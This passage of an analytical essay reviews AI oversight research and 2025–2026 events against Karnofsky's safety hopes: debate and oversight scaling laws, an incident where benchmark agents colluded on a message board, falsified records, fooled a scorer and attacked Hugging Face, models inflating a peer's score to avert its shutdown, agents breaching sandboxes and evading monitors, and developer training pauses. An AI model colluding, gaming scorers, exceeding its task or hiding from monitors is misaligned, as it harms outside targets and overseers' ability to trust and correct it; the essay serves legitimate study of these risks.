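which is far from the certainty Alice needs. If she can't find the divisor either, she has no way of telling which estimate to challenge. Bob has expressed a justified doubt without locating the error.

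The same numbers show the method's main limitation, since changing each estimate by a tenth of a percentage point moves the conclusion from certain to unlikely. The proof that an honest debater can win without far more computing power than its opponent applies only to stable arguments, where small changes like these don't affect the outcome. Some true claims may have no stable argument, or none that an honest system can find. The proof still improves on earlier theory, because it replaces the need to find every hidden error with a condition that researchers can try to test.

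AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else a developer would need to show. It considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research by reporting false results. The argument that the agent is safe has four parts: it has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest while in use, and its work can tolerate a few errors.

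The first part is hard to establish because a system that wanted to stay dishonest could avoid trying the honest moves that training would reward, so training might never reach the best strategy. Because of the last part, the argument applies to a company that can survive a few false results among thousands of experiments, but not to a job in which one lie would be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues present the sketch as a list of research problems to solve and do not claim that any existing system meets it.

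Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often a weaker supervisor would succeed, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a game and used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If a supervisor's rating in the game is $d$ points below its opponent's, its chance of winning is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

which is 50% when they are level and about 9% at a gap of 400. They had language models of different abilities play four games: debate, finding a backdoor in code, a war game, and Mafia, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly an enemy. This showed how a model's rating in each game depends on its general ability.

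They then considered the kind of chain Karnofsky described in 2022, in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. An invented example shows the trade-off between the size and number of steps. Suppose a supervisor has to cover a gap of 400 points, but checking work is easier than cheating, which gives the checker a 300-point advantage.

| Number of steps | Supervisor's net advantage at each step | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
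|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | +100 | 64% | 41% |
| 4 | +200 | 76% | 33% |

Each smaller step is safer, but more of them are needed, so the best number of steps here is two. For the real games, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight across a general gap of 400 points would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in finding backdoors and 9.4% in the war game. The rates are lower for larger gaps.

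The results undermine the idea that a chain of AI supervisors is safe just because each supervisor is only a little weaker than the system it supervises. Debate's better result fits the earlier experiments, in which arguing for the truth gave a weaker party some advantage. The figures don't predict what would happen at a real company, because the games are short and artificial, and a developer could combine several methods or stop when a check fails.

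### Agents that found one another

All of these methods assume that an AI system told to oppose or check another will do so. In July 2026, many agents that were supposed to work separately cooperated instead. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a target program using a specified weakness and bring back a secret code, or "flag", as proof. Hundreds of the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

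OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents had written. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research. Cotra, one of the METR researchers, had written the story of the eight-year-old heir. Their account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), mainly covers 7 to 13 July.

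OpenAI had unintentionally given some agents impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents found traces of other agents on a shared internal server, and one set up a message board there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using it. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

The agents quickly worked out how to produce any flag. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they started joint projects to fool it. One agent assigned hundreds of pieces of work, and others delegated parts of theirs. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents hoped that records there would show how the scorer worked, and learning this seems to have mattered more to them than finding answers to their tasks.

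About 700 agents took part in the attack. At its height, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected the research to be useful to everyone on the board. They were also generally inclined to help their peers. A passage quoted in readers' comments on the report describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

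Some agents also falsified parts of their own records. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, reports this in more than 7% of the transcripts in the dataset, all of them small and easily noticed tests. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They showed little interest in disguising their chains of thought, so the investigators could learn much about their motives.

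The investigation was limited to that one week at OpenAI's request, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the researchers said that any omission important to their conclusions was noted. They took no payment, but they spent only six days on site and couldn't examine OpenAI's safeguards or its earlier decisions.

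CyberScoop reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour to May, more than two months before the breach, and concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. OpenAI says it normally intends its agents to stay isolated, but lets models delegate work to other agents in some training examples. The models may have learned to cooperate from those examples and then done so where nobody wanted it, although the published evidence doesn't establish this.

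Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI's technical report (2026) states that the guardrails it uses for released products would have detected the later incident as unsafe. If so, the company had a working check and had not applied it to its own research. AI checks and balances can't help when nobody applies them, or when people don't act on a correct warning.

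### How close this came to the collusion Karnofsky feared

The critic Karnofsky describes keeps quiet about a dangerous plan in return for later favours. Among other differences, the agents in July were not supervising anyone.

| | The critic Karnofsky feared | The agents on the message board |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Checks another AI system | Worked on tasks of their own |
| Whom they deceive | Human supervisors | Mainly an automated scorer |
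| Reason to cooperate | Favours from AI systems that take control later | A cheat that would help all of them now, and a tendency to help peers |
| Communication | Hidden from people, or none at all | Unauthorised, but in text that people could read afterwards |

The incident is still relevant to several of his assumptions. The agents had a shared aim and a channel that nobody had approved, much like two of the routes to collusion he had described, and they got there without anyone designing the arrangement. They overcame practical obstacles that might have made collusion unlikely, such as finding one another, dividing up work and agreeing on rules for shared equipment, though they sometimes came into conflict. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity and a single unreleased model for most of it, which suggests that copies of the same model cooperate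 easily.

Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. This looks like evidence against what Karnofsky calls "indexical" aims, since an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to volunteer. But the volunteers often gave up little. Recruiters looked for agents that had little of their budget left, and told some that they had nothing to lose because the scorer would disqualify them anyway. The incident shows that agents were willing to help, but not how much they would give up when they had a good chance of succeeding alone.

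An agent would have gained nothing by exposing the others, because the benchmark rewarded only flags. The agents' silence shows what can happen without the rewards for reporting problems that Karnofsky proposes, but it doesn't show that those rewards would fail. In a related study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did, which supports Karnofsky's warning that developers have to test the team as well as its members.

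*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, from experiments in which one AI judges another. The researchers asked models to assess another AI system that would be shut down if it did badly. Some models inflated its score, although nobody had told them to protect it. This is a small-scale example of the kind of shielding Karnofsky had in mind. The scenarios were artificial, and the models may have been imitating the loyalty of human colleagues without any plan to gain power. In either case, the inflated score would mislead a developer who relied on it.

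A supervisor can also mislead people for reasons nobody understands. In the blind audit by Treutlein and colleagues, one of the harmless models gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. Bowman couldn't find any other clear sabotage by that model, so it may have been an isolated error.

But AI monitors often do report systems like themselves. In the study of automated researchers, a monitor scanned the agents' work, including their chains of thought, and Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, all by other copies of Opus 4.8. Most of these agents had rerun a method to get a higher score by chance, but eight had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that approved their proposals. Chen and colleagues note, however, that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and nobody knows how many cases the monitors missed.

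Developers have begun to test for collusion directly. In January 2026, Anthropic added scenarios to Petri in which several agents collude. Like other tests of AI behaviour, these are less reliable if the model recognises that it is being tested. The investigators of the July attack had better evidence, because the agents had left a record of what they actually did. They used AI systems to help read that record and had no strong reason to suspect those systems of sabotage. Researchers who investigate a more capable model may not be able to trust their AI systems in the same way.

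The evidence from these two years strengthens Karnofsky's claim that AI systems rewarded for finding problems will reveal some real ones. It modestly supports his assumption that people can judge which reports are right, mainly where the AI can point to a transcript or a test that settles the question. His assumption that AI systems won't collude too well is weaker than it was in 2022, because agents have now coordinated on a large scale without permission and some models have protected others in experiments. No one has tested whether AI supervisors would conspire against people to gain power later.

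## 2025 and 2026: did developers hold back until safety work caught up?

In 2022 Karnofsky hoped that the leading AI companies would accept long delays for safety. Limited AI depends on this more than his other two hopes do. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or postponed some of their training, so we can check how long they waited and why they resumed.

### Karnofsky's view from inside Anthropic

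Karnofsky had joined Anthropic by July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him at length for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, published as *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Asked to rate humanity's handling of AI from 0 to 10, he said "probably pretty close to a 0". He was happy for people to rush ahead with most technologies and fix problems as they came up. But he thought AI might be the second species ever able to transform the world, and that companies were racing to create it for money.

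He nevertheless put the odds of a good outcome at roughly 50/50, even if people stay reckless. In early 2023 he had claimed only that the chance of avoiding a takeover was above 10% if AI safety research stood still. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but he does seem to have become more hopeful, and one part of the interview has the heading "Holden sees less dignity but has more hope". ("Success without dignity" is his name for muddling through despite incompetence.)

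He describes two things that would support more hope. The earliest AI systems of roughly human ability may be somewhat misaligned without all of them seeking power, and fairly simple measures could then get useful work out of them. Researchers can also now study models deliberately trained to misbehave and test whether a remedy works, which was hard with the weaker systems of 2022.

Karnofsky thinks even a few months with such systems could yield millions of person-years of work. One million person-years in three months would take four million AI workers at human speed, or 400,000 working ten times as fast. That much work could transform safety research if developers assign the AI workers to it and wait for the results.

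Karnofsky doesn't expect developers to wait just because someone else does. He thinks too many of those involved don't believe in the risks or don't mind taking them. He therefore disagrees with the many people worried about AI who see a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to slow down but fears being overtaken. He expects that Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it dropped out, and that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries left the field.

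This is his case for working at Anthropic. A company at the frontier can develop safety measures cheap enough for others to copy, try out policies that regulators could later require, and gather evidence about what advanced AI can do. He also says the risk can't become low without government policy. His stake in Anthropic is a reason to be wary of his conclusion that careful people ought to keep competing, but his argument includes a claim about rivals that later events can partly test.

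### General agents and AI that helps build AI

Developers did not stay with limited systems. OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra with its largest training run to that point, using more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers within days of its launch on 3 September. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and cut the price for developers by 20%.

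GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that it rates "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help improve AI systems. The tests, which thezvi describes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, include finding out why real OpenAI experiments failed, writing faster programs for the company's chips, and cutting the training time of a small language model. They measure whether a model can do parts of AI research, not how much of the research it does.

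Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, with automation playing a secondary role so far. But he thinks AI may help discover better pretraining methods as early as 2027, and that AI could then advance faster than the techniques for understanding and supervising it.

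In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been close to a written version of Karnofsky's condition, because it made further development depend on the state of safety work. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and it did delay some training later that year, but outsiders could no longer hold it to the pledge.

### OpenAI stops training twice

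After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs resumed under stricter rules, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run once new safety and security requirements were in place, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

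OpenAI spent part of that time on a new monitoring system. Classifiers check a model's activations at every piece of text it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI models, which review the model's actions and any available reasoning. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

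This puts two of Karnofsky's hopes to practical use. Simple internal readings show where to look, and AI systems investigate before people do. He also wanted a cautious company to spend its time on this kind of work, though a detector for unauthorised actions doesn't establish that a model has no unintended aims.

The next pause came within a month. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI kept the models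 cut off from the internet.

OpenAI says the agents found no easily exploited route to the internet that would also have hidden their activity from its monitors. But in a pilot outside review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its product safeguards, but that they hadn't verified this.

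Both pauses were responses to something that had already gone wrong, and OpenAI alone decided when it had done enough. Eleven days is enough time to find and repair software flaws, but hardly enough to learn why a model looks for ways out of its environment or to show that a new training method has removed that tendency.

### Restricted access to a stronger model

OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's strongest cyber functions because it judged that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It gave these functions first to a small group of testers and planned wider access for defenders later. For everyone else, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

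None of this removed the ability from the model. A system trained without certain information, like the models in *Deep Ignorance*, can't reveal it, but Astra could do the dangerous work for anyone who got past its safeguards, or on its own initiative if it were misaligned. OpenAI recognised the risk from misalignment and added monitors that stop actions users haven't authorised.

The restrictions stayed in place while the abilities they covered grew. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts on a set of recently disclosed browser flaws, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default limits and acknowledged that the new model was less useful than the old one for permitted security work. The company therefore accepted a commercial cost to control access, but it kept building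 models that needed more control.

OpenAI took a stronger step with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it never released to customers. It said in late September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The model had problems staying within what users had authorised and telling them about the work it had done. Nearly two months later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports.

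The replacement may well have been better than the model OpenAI shelved. But it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had, to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, one of the areas where GPT-6.1 had fallen short. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors of its chain of thought. The two-month delay gave customers a model that OpenAI was willing to release, but it was no easier to oversee than its predecessor.

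### Anthropic's six weeks

In its main delay, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The company says no incident prompted the delay. Its chief executive announced it on 30 November in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up to a September essay. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

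That remark shows how different the real situation was from Magma's. Magma, Karnofsky's imaginary company, could spend six months on safety and still expect to be first. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by spending six weeks on safety.

Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers off improving its models' abilities and onto alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, which makes up for part of the delay. Amodei said the company would extend the pause if security wasn't good enough by January. Anthropic had already halted work in some of its training environments earlier in the year.

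Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining starts. It also gives one reason to believe the company: Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic kept releasing models in the meantime, with Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

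| Decision | How long it lasted | What ended it | What it limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | New safety and security requirements | Training |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | Security tests and repairs | Training and internal use |
| Limits on Astra's cyber functions | From launch; tighter for GPT-6.2 in November | Nothing so far | Access |
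| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Nearly two months | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra | Access |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks, planned to end in January | Anthropic's own judgment of its progress | Training |

The training pauses delayed stronger systems, but none limited how strong the next system could be. Karnofsky's condition requires something closer to a limit that developers would raise only when they knew how to make the next system safe.

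### Proposals to limit the models themselves

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed such a ceiling. Developers would agree not to train models past a common limit until researchers reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring them, such as an alternative to reading the chain of thought. He would base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the piece of text that actually comes next at position $i$, then over $N$ pieces

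$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of 40% has a loss of about 0.92 and a perplexity of 2.5, equivalent to a choice among 2.5 equally likely options. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki expects that new abilities may appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, that range means a perplexity of about 2.

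Perplexity is appealing because a developer can measure it during pretraining, before anyone has turned the model into an agent. But reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining score, and Exame adds that companies test on different data. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures. He named no initial limit or date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea.

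Amodei proposes a waiting period of 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic won't use the model for research on making later models more capable, but may use it for alignment and security. He also wants a law that makes every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Such a wait is a brief version of what Karnofsky hoped for in 2022, since developers would use the newest system for safety work before using it to help build its successor.

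A repeated wait matters more than a single pause if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose the next generation of models takes 26 weeks to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ten generations would then take

$$26 + 13 + 6.5 + \cdots \approx 52 \text{ weeks}$$

A single six-week pause extends this to 58 weeks. A 60-day wait in each generation adds about 86 weeks, for a total of 138. The figures are invented, and the real effect would be smaller because people and older models could keep working during each wait. But the example shows why a pause that looks long today might make little difference once development accelerates.

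Neither proposal had become an agreement or a law by early December. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. The statement says that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to slow frontier development as a whole don't exist.

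Amodei changed his position during 2026. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he criticised people who had earlier called for extreme measures without enough evidence. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He proposed starting with independent evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among developers in democracies, and eventually including China. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's leader dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

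These reactions only partly fit Karnofsky's view of the race. The heads of rival companies didn't treat Anthropic's call as a chance to get ahead, at least in public, and OpenAI has delayed training and releases of its own. The employees' statement describes the coordination problem that he said was not there. But it is easy to express support in public, and the two most powerful governments behaved much like the players he had in mind, who don't want to slow down.

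### A pessimist's and a moderate's reading

The blogger thezvi is pessimistic about these events. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he objects to Amodei's assumption that competent engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Anthropic hopes competitors will copy its example, but it also has to race them to superintelligence, which makes them race harder. He argues that if even the best company's practices are badly inadequate, spreading them doesn't justify intensifying the race. He sees the same problem in GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so the similar scores suggest to him that developers are falling behind on alignment.

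M. G. Siegler, a technology writer, described OpenAI's first pause more moderately in Siegler (2026), *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. He compared the situation to a yellow flag in a Formula One race, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He thought a White House plan to vet new models and Hassabis's proposal for a body to test them could become the basis for something more lasting, but noted that nobody had formally agreed to slow down. A reader of StanislavKrym's post also thought Anthropic had done more than delay a model, because moving researchers to safety work is expensive.

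In Siegler's comparison, Formula One drivers slow down together because the rules forbid overtaking, and race officials decide when it is safe to speed up. In 2026 each AI company decided for itself when to slow down and when to speed up again. The moderate reading is right that these measures were real sacrifices, since a company that only wanted good publicity would have had little reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra or run monitors that use a fifth more computing power. But the pessimist is closer to the truth about Karnofsky's condition, because each pause lasted until a company had strengthened its defences, and then development continued toward systems that were stronger and in some respects harder to oversee.

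This evidence weakens the central assumption behind limited AI, that restricted systems could do enough safety work before developers built unrestricted ones. It gives some support to Karnofsky's 2022 hope that leading companies would accept delays, but only delays of weeks or a few months, and most of that support comes from two companies. No one has tested whether restricted systems could have done enough if developers had waited longer.
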